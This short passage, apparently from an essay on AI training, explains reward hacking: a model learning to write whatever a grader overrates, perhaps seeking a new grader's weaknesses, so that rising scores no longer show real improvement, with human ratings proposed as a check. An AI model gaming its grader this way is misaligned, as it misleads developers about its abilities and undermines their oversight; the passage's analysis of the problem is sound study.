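Correcting a grader's known biases may not be enough if a model learns to aim for whatever it predicts the grader will score highly. A model that has only learned to write ornate sentences would lose the habit if training stopped rewarding it, but a model that targets the grader might search for the next grader's weaknesses instead.

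A developer also can't tell from the training grader's scores whether the writing has improved, because those scores should rise both if the model learns to write better and if it learns to write what the grader overrates. Human ratings of a sample from before and after training would help distinguish the two. A different model could do some of this checking for less money, but it might share the first grader's biases.
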